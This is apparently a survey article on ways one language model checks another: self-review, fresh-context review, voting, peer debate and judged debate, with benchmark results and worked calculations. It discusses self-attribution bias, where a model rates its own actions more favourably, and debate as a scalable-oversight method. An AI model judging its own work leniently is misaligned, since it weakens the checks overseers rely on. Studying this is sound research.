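# Debate and independent review between language models: when a judge gains from a separate context

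## How one language model checks another

A language model is a program that continues text. It can answer questions, and it can also check finished work by producing a list of mistakes, some of them real. Developers rely heavily on models for checking. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them, monitors rate the risk of an action before it runs, and one model's verdict on another's answer can serve as the reward in training. The checking model may be the one that did the work, another copy of it, or a model from a different company. It may be given the whole history of the work or only the result.

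### Contexts, turns and sessions

A model's context is all the text it has available when it answers: instructions, conversation, files, the results of any tools it has used, and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens in context (a token is a word or part of one). Accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect known as context rot.

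A conversation reaches the model as a series of turns. User turns contain what a person, or a program acting for one, sends, and assistant turns contain what the model has produced. The model itself keeps no record of these turns. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who wants a third reply has to send the first two exchanges again with the new question. OpenAI also describes its text requests as "independent and stateless". Both companies can store the conversation so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to read the earlier text each time.

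A new session of the same model has the same weights, the numbers set in training, and therefore the same built-in knowledge, which Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* calls parametric memory. But it has no memory of earlier sessions, writes Song (2026) in *Cross-Context Review*, "whether one second or one year has passed". Some information can still carry over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project file of standing instructions at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *best practices* for the tool. It can also load notes that the model wrote in previous sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25KB, as Anthropic explains elsewhere. A wrong note would then reach both the session that writes a program and the session that reviews it.

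Because the whole conversation is resent each time, a developer can write the assistant turns instead of using the model's own. Researchers use this to keep a piece of work the same and change only where it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate an action in the same response that produced it, in the next turn, or in a new context where the identical action appeared in a user turn. If the rating is more favorable in the first two cases, they call the difference self-attribution bias. They also distinguish on-policy judging, where the model rates work it generated, from off-policy judging, where the work came from elsewhere.

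### One program, five arrangements

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that counts the working days between two dates, including both the first day and the last. The model writes this:

```python
def working_days(start, end):
    count = 0
    for i in range((end - start).days):
        if (start + timedelta(days=i)).weekday() < 5:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The loop stops a day early. From a Monday to the Friday of the same week, the function returns 4 instead of 5, and adding 1 inside `range` fixes it. This is an off-by-one error, one of the kinds that Song planted in test files. It is an error only because of what the user asked for. Many programs leave the last day out on purpose, and the code above would be correct for them.

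In self-review, the user asks the model to check a program it wrote earlier in the same conversation. The context then holds the original request, the program in an assistant turn, any discussion in between, and the new instruction. On recent Claude models, it also holds the model's reasoning from the earlier turn, which the interface keeps by default.

For a fresh-context review, someone copies the program into a new session in a user turn. What else goes in with it varies. The reviewer in *Cross-Context Review* received only the work and a standard instruction to check facts, internal consistency, fitness for the real environment, possible misreadings and completeness. In some conditions of a later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the reviewer also received the original request. Without the request, a reviewer of the working-day function cannot know that the last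 day should count and can at most point out the ambiguity. Claude Code's review step is a compromise that gives the reviewer the changed lines and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. The reviewer decides which findings to list, and the author's session or a person then decides what to fix.

A majority vote needs a different sort of question, one whose answer comes from a fixed set. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) named this method self-consistency. Two correct programs will seldom match letter for letter, so the question becomes whether the function does what the user asked, yes or no. Five separate sessions, say, each get the request, the program and that question, and each writes out its reasoning and an answer. A few lines of ordinary code then discard the reasoning and take the most common answer.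 No session reads another's output, so if only one traces the loop correctly, it has one vote out of five and cannot show the others what it found.

Peer debate gives it a way. It starts from the same separate answers, but then every session reads the others' and may revise, the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A compact statement comes from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. Write *x* for the question and *y*(*i*, *t*) for the answer of model *i* after round *t*. Then

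*y*(*i*, *t*) = *D*(*x*; *R*(*i*, *t*)),

where *D* is one round of debate and *R*(*i*, *t*) is the set of answers from round *t* − 1 that model *i* can see, its own included. After the last round the models' answers go to a vote. With zero rounds the whole thing reduces to a majority vote, which makes the two easy to compare. In the example, a session that first passed the function might now read that another one tried Monday to Friday and got 4. It might equally read three confident answers that the code is fine. The count still decides, but the votes have stopped being separate.

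In judged debate, models argue and a separate judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training game with a human judge. In the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a program and defends it, while a critic declares whether it agrees and argues for that position. The two write simultaneously in each round, so neither can read the other's current speech. The judge reads the task, the program and the speeches, then rules the program correct or incorrect. For example, the critic might write that `range(4)` covers only Monday to Thursday, and the proposer might answer that leaving out the end date is standard practice. The judge can then check whether the request includes the end date.

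Consultancy is debate without the critic, so a single model argues for its answer before the judge. If the consultant makes no arguments, the judge has only the task and the answer. This is close to a fresh-context review, except that it ends in a verdict instead of a list of findings.

### Four meanings of "independent"

People call nearly all of these checks independent, but they mean different things by the word. A checker can have a separate session, so that its context leaves out the history of the work. It can be a separate model, with different weights. It can have separate evidence, such as the output of a test, that doesn't depend on the author's account. Or it can have an opposed incentive, so that it does better when it shows the author to be wrong. The five arrangements, in their simplest forms, compare as follows.

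| Arrangement | Separate session | Separate model | Separate evidence | Opposed incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | No | No | Only if the author runs the code | No |
| Fresh-context review | Yes | Optional | Only if the reviewer runs the code | No, though the prompt asks for faults |
| Majority vote | Yes, for every answer | Optional, usually no | No | No |
| Peer debate | For the first answers only | Optional, usually no | No | No |
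| Judged debate | Yes, for the judge | Often, for the judge | Only if someone runs the code | Between the debaters |

Any of the four can occur without the others. A new session of the same model has a clean context but the same weights, so it shares any misconception from training. Another company's model that receives the entire conversation has different weights but the same history. An author that runs its function on a single week during self-review, and gets 4, has separate evidence but no other separation.

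Two agents can make the same mistake even when their sessions are thoroughly separated. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system where one agent writes code from a written contract while another writes tests from the same contract, without access to the code or to any shared conversation. Its designers warn that the two may have the same blind spots if their training data overlap or if the contract is incomplete. For example, if the contract for the working-day function doesn't say to include the last day, the program and the test can both leave that day out, and the test passes.

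There is more disagreement about how much a second model adds. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a scheme for classifying verification methods, treats another language model's answer as external but not independent, because the same mechanism generates its errors. It does count the result of running the code as independent. The rule about models seems too strict as a blanket rule, since how often two models go wrong on the same items can be measured and may differ between pairs. The point about execution is harder to dispute. A record of what an agent did may leave out the final state of the files or accounts it changed, and a checker that reads only the record can't recover it. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) therefore runs its own checks and reports any that fail or cannot run as "not verified".

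Opposed incentives are the easiest of the four to overstate. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, training rewards each debater for winning. With an off-the-shelf model, the opposition often comes only from a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find faults will usually report some even when the work is sound. The critic that Elasky and colleagues used was free to agree with the proposer, so both models in a debate could be on the same side.

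Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* lists four kinds of independence, which are context, temporal, structural and model independence. Context independence means that the reviewer's findings follow *P*(findings | artifact) rather than *P*(findings | artifact, *G*), where *G* is the conversation that produced the artifact. Temporal independence means that the reviewer makes a single pass with no memory of earlier reviews, and structural independence means that the reviewer does not work as the author's subordinate. Withholding the request from the reviewer is a separate setting, called information restriction. The list does not include independence of evidence or incentives. In the paper's experiment, every review by a second model took place in a fresh session, so the results cannot show whether using a second model would help if the reviewer had read the whole conversation.

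### Scoring a checker

Say a longer file contains 5 real errors, and a reviewer reports 4 findings, of which 2 are real. Precision is the share of findings that are true, 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of real errors found, 2/5 = 0.40. A reviewer can push recall up by flagging every line, at the price of precision, so researchers often combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44.

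The other two findings are false positives, meaning the reviewer reported errors that aren't errors. When a judge evaluates answers, a false positive is a wrong answer it accepts, so the term describes a judge that is too lenient but a reviewer that is too harsh.

These numbers depend on someone knowing what the real errors are. Experimenters usually plant the errors, so reporting a real bug that nobody planted lowers a reviewer's precision, as happens in Song's scoring. Song's automatic matching can also give too much credit, because it accepts a finding that names the right line even if the finding misdescribes the problem.

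Elasky and colleagues report judges' macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. But its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect".

Checkers that give a score instead of a verdict are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 when models rated a code patch in a new context, 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the patch, and 0.89 when it came in the same response.

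### The question

When does a judge benefit from having its own context, and how much of that benefit comes from the separate session rather than from a different model, a test result or an opponent? Advocates of peer debate argue that models that read one another's answers catch mistakes each would have missed alone. Others reply that most of the benefit comes from having several separate answers, and that voting on them gives that benefit without discussion. Supporters of fresh-context review argue that a reviewer that never saw the work being done has to judge the work as written. Those who favour judged debate think a judge can rule on work it could not have checked unaided, provided that an opponent has a reason to point out the flaws.

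## The case for letting models discuss their answers

The argument for peer debate starts from the observation that separate attempts at a hard question go wrong in different ways, even when one model makes all of them. When Du and colleagues asked several copies of ChatGPT for biographies of computer scientists, the copies often gave inconsistent facts. When the model was confident about a fact, the copies agreed on it and were very hard to persuade otherwise. Asking a copy how confident it was didn't distinguish these cases, because it reported high confidence in everything. Comparing answers can therefore show where the mistakes are likely to be.

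The argument also assumes that a flaw is easier to recognize than to avoid. The writer of a solution has to get every step right, while a reader only has to notice one step that doesn't follow, and a rival solution shows the reader where to look. Du and colleagues compare this to a student who calculates the area of a triangle in two ways during an exam and rechecks both if the results differ.

If both assumptions hold, a model that reads other solutions should drop wrong steps more often than right ones. In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly counted 595 gems, while another set up the wrong equation and got 225. After reading the first solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 one round later. Discussion let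 the second copy use a step from the first solution to correct its own, whereas a vote could only have chosen between the two original totals.

The best evidence for debate comes from questions where most agents are wrong at first, so a majority vote fails. Du and colleagues found cases where every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models and found that debate overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities when the agents were identical, and 63.7% when the team mixed different models. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse, but debate did no better than voting when both were allowed the same number of answers.

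Even if wrong answers are easier to dislodge than right ones, discussion can lower accuracy. Say a share *a* of the agents are right before they read one another, a share *f* of the wrong ones then switch to the right answer, and a share *h* of the right ones switch to a wrong answer. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − *a*) *f* > *a* *h*.

When half the agents start out right, *f* just has to exceed *h*. When 90% do, *f* has to be more than nine times as large as *h*. So the case for debate is strongest on questions the models often get wrong.

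### The original experiment

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, over two rounds. In round one, the agents answer separately. In round two, a program pastes the other two agents' full replies, including their reasoning, into each agent's conversation, with a request to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. The agents usually agree before the final vote.

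The wording of the prompt matters because the models were "agreeable" and quickly gave up their own answers. A prompt that made them keep their answers longer slowed agreement but improved the final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The experiment covered six tasks and compared debate with a single answer, with self-review, and with a majority vote.

| Task | Single answer | Self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
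|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six two-digit numbers (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Best next chess move (engine's score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

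Voting doesn't work on free text, so the biographies have no voting score. This gives debate a practical advantage, since people often ask models for free text.

Debate came first on all six tasks. Self-review lowered the scores on GSM8K and MMLU, so reviewing an answer a second time can't by itself explain debate's gains on those two tasks. But debate led voting there by only about 4 points, roughly the size of the margins of error. Debate also generated six answers per question, while the vote generated three. Choi and colleagues later attributed most of the gain from debate to voting.

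Accuracy on arithmetic kept rising with more agents and more rounds of debate. Du and colleagues also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 math problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and together they solved 17. This fits the idea that different models make different mistakes, though 20 problems is a very small sample.

These results are for models from 2023. Ferreira and colleagues used small models for their 2026 test because debate can no longer improve the strongest models' scores on benchmarks like these. They also found that long debates helped less, since nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

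### Choosing which answers to pass on

Long debates disappoint partly because agents that read the same messages start to make the same mistakes. In tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found limited gains in accuracy after three rounds, and the models agreed on a wrong answer more often than when each only reflected on its own.

A standard formula gives the size of this loss. If the answers of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

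*N*(eff) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With *ρ* = 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent ones, and eight are worth only 1.8. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it applies only loosely to votes.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, try to keep the answers different by controlling what each agent reads. After every round, an additional language model call takes in all the replies and the current majority answer, selects the agents whose opinions differ most from one another and from the majority, and returns only their numbers. A program then passes on those agents' original messages, so the selecting model can't distort them. If the model selects nobody, the program passes on every message. Each agent also sees the majority answer and an uncertainty score for each message.

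The paper illustrates the method with the sum 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22, which equals 124. Two of three agents left out the 7 and answered 117. In an ordinary debate the majority kept its wrong answer, but with selected messages the group changed its answer to 124.

The main test used four agents on six tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K, formal logic, medicine, commonsense questions and choosing harmless replies. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

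| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

The gain over voting is 1 to 3 points for the three larger models and 6 points for the smallest, though the 6 is probably an overestimate. Much of it comes from GSM8K, where the four-agent vote is listed at 49.4. The two-agent vote has exactly the same score, and a separate table of four-agent results lists the vote at 60.4. Using the vote scores from that table, the smallest model's average gain is about 3.5 points.

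The averages also include tasks where selection didn't help. Falcon3-7B gained almost 10 points over the vote on formal logic, but it lost 5 on choosing harmless replies and nearly 2 on arithmetic. Llama3.1-8B gained nothing on GSM8K, and neither did Qwen2.5-3B on commonsense questions. With only two agents, there is little disagreement to select from, and Falcon3-7B scored 72.1 on GSM8K against 83.3 for the vote. With eight agents, the method beat the vote on most tasks.

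Nguyen and colleagues report each debate method's score from the better of two rounds. This favors debate, because someone using the method would have to know in advance when to stop. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.7 after one round of debate but 67.3 after two, while the vote scored 73.0.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from preserving disagreement. On that arithmetic task, ordinary debate scored 46.3, and the score still rose to 73.0 when the selecting model kept the most similar answers instead of the most different ones. Most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the method, such as showing agents the majority answer or giving them less to read.

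### Training a model to use other answers

Choosing better messages won't help an agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to train this skill, which they call private critique. They build on a model by Choi and colleagues in which only counting other agents' answers doesn't change an agent's expected chance of being right.

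To see why, treat an agent's belief as 10 points spread over the possible answers, with 4 on the right one, so its chance of answering correctly is *p* = 0.4. It reads five answers and adds a point for each. If the other agents are also right 40% of the time, 2 of the 5 new points go to the right answer on average, and *p* stays at 6/15 = 0.4. Now suppose the agent also checks the arguments and hands out 5 points of its own. If it puts 3 of them on the right answer, where its old belief would have put 2, then *p* rises to 9/20 = 0.45. The extra point is the critique advantage, *δ*. In general,

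expected new *p* = old *p* + *δ* / (*S* + *C*),

where *S* is the number of points before the round and *C* the number added during it. The same advantage in the next round adds only 1/30, because the total has grown. This matches the common finding that debates improve early and then level off. If *δ* is negative, reading the others makes the agent worse.

Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, extends a standard way of training models on math, in which the model writes eight solutions to a problem and training rewards those with the right final answer. Liu and colleagues then take two of the eight and present one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. In the version that worked best, one solution has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. The model has to find where the two conflict, criticize the errors and settle on an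 answer, and training again rewards it for being right. The two solutions are assigned to these roles at random, so the model would do poorly if it always deferred to the other agent or never changed its mind.

They tested the trained models in groups of five, with one round of debate, on the math benchmarks MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives the average accuracy of the initial vote, then the accuracy after debate, both in percent.

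| Model | Standard training | With self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

Debate barely improved on the vote after standard training, but it added 1.7 to 4.9 points after self-debate training. More training alone doesn't explain this, because the 4B model still gained 4.0 points from debate after a shortened run that used less computation than the standard one. The largest gains came on the harder competition problems. For the 8B model, debate raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.0% on AMC and from 25.6% to 32.2% on AIME 2025. But an AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME gain amounts to about two problems.

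MATH500 is the easiest of the four benchmarks, and debate either barely changed accuracy there or lowered it. With standard training, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.1%. About 7.5% of the agents' answers went from right to wrong, and 5.8% went from wrong to right. Since the model solves roughly 83% of these problems alone, agents corrected about a third of their wrong answers and abandoned only about a tenth of their right ones. They dropped wrong answers more readily than right ones, which fits the argument for debate, but they had too few wrong answers for the corrections to outnumber the new errors.

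Self-debate training reversed the balance, so that more answers improved (6.1%) than got worse (4.9%). The group's accuracy still fell, from 87.0% to 85.9%. Individual agents had become slightly more accurate, but their votes were probably less independent, so voting corrected fewer of the remaining errors.

Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong answers crowd out short right ones. In one example, the task was to simplify (−*k* + 4) + (−2 + 3*k*), which gives 2*k* + 2. One agent invented a further question about the coefficient of *k* and answered 2. Two rounds later, an agent that had originally answered correctly was working on the invented question too.

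Outside math, the benefit was small. On four other benchmarks, debate between the math-trained models improved on the vote by an average of 0.2 points. Scores rose on medical and commonsense questions but fell slightly on choosing harmless replies and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. When the agents wrote news summaries, the standard quality scores dropped with each round of debate.

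The models also may not recognize flaws at all. A language model acting as judge scored the correctness of the 4B model's critiques on AIME 2024 at 0.46 out of 3 before training and 0.47 after. Even so, far more answers improved than got worse. The agents may have recognized a better solution without being able to say what was wrong with their own, or they may have benefited only from another attempt with more material.

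The two refinements address different premises. Nguyen and colleagues address the premise that models make different errors, which is true of their first answers but less so once every agent has read the same majority view. Liu and colleagues address the premise that a reader can recognize a flaw, and so also the conclusion that reading other solutions removes more errors than it adds. Neither group tested the two refinements together, but the MATH500 result suggests that better critics would still need a way to stay different from one another.

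## The case for separate answers and a vote

Critics of peer debate credit its gains to the vote, and their case starts with simple arithmetic.

Suppose five sessions answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If five sessions answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Voting adds 8 points of accuracy without making any individual session more accurate. With 25 sessions, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. But if each session has only a 40% chance, voting lowers accuracy, and the majority of five is right just 32% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. If the right answer has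 a 40% chance and three wrong ones have 20% each, five sessions pick the right one about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent once the question is fixed. Five sessions that always give the same answer are no more accurate than one. The 0.6 also has to hold for the particular question, which a benchmark average can't establish. Suppose a model averages 60% on yes-or-no questions because it has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of them and a 0.3 chance on the rest. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers, so accuracy rises to 99% on the first half and drops to 16% on the second, and overall accuracy falls to 58%.

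Choi and colleagues prove that the vote becomes reliable as the group grows, if the right answer is the most likely one. With *K* possible answers and a lead in probability of Δ over the runner-up, their guarantee applies once there are more than *K*/Δ² sessions, which is 100 in the four-answer example. For groups of five, the exact sums above are more informative.

### Why discussion leaves the average belief where it was

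In Choi and colleagues' counting model, reading other agents' answers doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. If an agent starts with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6, and its expected belief after reading the other answers is still 0.6.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to turn counts into uncertain probabilities. One draw might give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the next 0.45, but the average over many draws is 0.6. The agent then samples its answer from the probabilities it drew. Each answer it reads from another agent adds one to the count for that answer.

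Take an agent with counts of 3 and 2 that reads one peer with the same belief. The peer is right with probability 0.6, which moves the agent's belief to 4/6 = 0.667. Otherwise the belief drops to 3/6 = 0.5. The expected new belief is

0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

This works for any numbers. If the agent's counts add up to *S*, its belief is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from agents with the same belief, then

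expected new belief = (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

This quantity is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Another example is the share of each color in a Pólya urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share in any one urn can drift a long way, but the average over many urns stays the same.

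The theorem rules out only a tendency in either direction, so a single debate can still go well or badly. It also applies to each agent's belief, not to the final vote, which can get slightly less accurate in this model. For example, if five agents start with counts of 3 and 2 and each reads all five answers, including its own, they then share a new belief between 0.3 and 0.8. The vote is right 68% of the time before the debate, 94% if the belief rises to 0.8, and 32% if it falls to 0.4. On average, the vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7% after one round.

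The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. That holds when identical agents all read one another. If the agents differ, discussion moves their beliefs closer together. Two agents with five counts each and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 would move, on average, to 0.74 and 0.46. Their mean stays at 0.6 because the stronger agent's belief falls by as much as the weaker one's rises. The condition can also fail when each agent reads only some of the others, though Choi and colleagues found that belief stayed roughly constant in that case too.

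### Seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested two small open models, with five agents per question. The arithmetic test had 100 problems, and the others had between 126 and 300. The table shows accuracy in percent. The debate results are from after two rounds, in which every agent read all the other agents' responses.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: single | Vote | Debate | Llama3.1-8B: single | Vote | Debate |
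|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
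| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The vote beat debate by about 3 points on average for both models. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% and 67.6% after five rounds. Letting each agent read only some of the other agents' replies made little difference. Debates in which a central agent combined the replies averaged at best 66.7% and 60.9%, below a single agent.

The Qwen result is less clear than the average suggests, because the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. Debate won four of the other five tests and tied one, with an average lead of 1.3 points across the five. With so few questions per test, gaps of a point or two don't mean much. With Llama, the vote also led on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

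The arithmetic scores don't fit the martingale prediction. Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking how often individual agents were right from round 1 to round 5, and accuracy stayed mostly flat, though the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. But their round 1 comes after the first exchange of answers, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while the average agent in round 1 got 54%.

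After two rounds, the average agent was right on 49% of the problems and the group's vote on 76%. Persuasion probably didn't cause this gap, because agents that had talked one another into the same mistake would score about as well as their group. Garbled or cut-off final answers seem a likelier explanation, in which case part of the vote's lead on arithmetic comes from formatting.

Choi and colleagues found that answer formatting can change which method wins. When they told agents to put the final answer in curly brackets, the vote beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. Debate won by 75.3% to 67.0% under the answer-reading rules from Du and colleagues' original experiment, which marked many correct answers wrong. Some of debate's early success may have come from the second round giving agents another chance to put their answers in a readable format.

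The pattern held in a few other settings. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%. Three GPT-4 agents did about as well with a vote as with debate on four benchmarks. But when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and the vote 82.4%, which is some evidence that variety among the agents helps.

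Results with somewhat newer models are similar. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.4% with the vote and 74.8% with debate, below the 80.0% it scored alone. But GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with debate on the hardest math problems, scoring 86.4% against 84.7% with the vote. In both cases debate used more than twice as many tokens.

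Choi and colleagues also asked how much debate could gain if agents stopped abandoning right answers. In one version, an agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, well above the vote's accuracy. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also overstates what better persuasion could achieve, since even an agent that guessed at random each round would benefit from it.

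They then used the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, agents switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both versions averaged about 76%, up from 73% for ordinary debate and close to the 76.9% that the vote had reached without discussion.

### What changes if right answers count for more

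The martingale result depends on every answer adding exactly one count, so a careful derivation has the same effect as a lucky guess. But the argument for debate is that a reader can tell the two apart, and the model leaves that ability out. Liu and colleagues add it back with their critique advantage.

Yoa and colleagues contrast Choi's theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues. In Hu's model, agents treat each reply as evidence about an underlying concept. Under some further conditions, debate beats the vote if at least one first-round reply fits the true concept better than any false one. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents do with a good argument. Which theorem describes real models has to be tested empirically.

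Yoa and colleagues' own system lets a lead agent answer alone and consults another agent only if the token probabilities in the lead's answer suggest low confidence. On MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the lowest token probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% when it was below 0.5. With Gemini, the system scored 87.2%, about the same as the vote, using roughly a fifth of the tokens.

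Agents can also weight each other's answers by confidence during the debate. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds 0.8 for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one, because its peer tends to sound surer when it is right. Its belief in the right answer moves from 0.6 to 3.8/5.8 = 0.655 with probability 0.6, and to 3/5.4 = 0.556 with probability 0.4. The expected belief rises to 0.615, so discussion helps on average.

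*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and adds a more varied start. It offers a proof that expected belief rises if confidence goes with correctness, meaning that right answers receive a larger share of the total confidence than their frequency alone would give them. The proof wrongly treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and the condition isn't quite sufficient. If confidence in right answers varies between full and almost none while wrong answers always get a middling score, expected belief can fall slightly even when right answers have the higher average confidence. The conclusion still holds in ordinary cases like the one above.

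For the varied start, they sampled ten answers and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions where at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen gain is surprisingly large because the number of distinct answers per question rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, so about three in four of the extra answers must have been right.

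A group may not choose the right answer even when one of its agents has proposed it. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that more distinct starting answers never make success less likely. That's often false when agents only count answers. If four of five agents are right, replacing two of those four with agents that hold rare wrong answers lowers the expected belief in the right answer. Variety helps only if agents can recognize a good answer. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and improvement was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, which is statistically significant but close to zero.

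The confidence part requires training. Agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Their reward is log *w* if the answer is right and log(1 − *w*) if it is wrong, where *w* is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 6 gives the highest average reward, so agents don't benefit from exaggerating. A second stage of training rewards agents for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and confidence scores. During this stage, the agents began to ignore one another and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a reward for phrases like "I agree" and "convinced", which may have taught the agents to sound engaged more than to consider one another's answers.

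They ran five agents for five rounds on six benchmarks: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Training used data from the first four. These are the average accuracies over all six, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
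| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Ordinary debate again scored below the vote, as Choi and colleagues found. With a varied start, debate roughly matched or slightly beat the vote, except on MMLU, where it scored 2 points lower for both models. The full method beat the vote by 1.7 and 2.4 points. The voting models had no extra training, so a fairer comparison is with debaters trained without confidence. Compared with them, adding confidence gained 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

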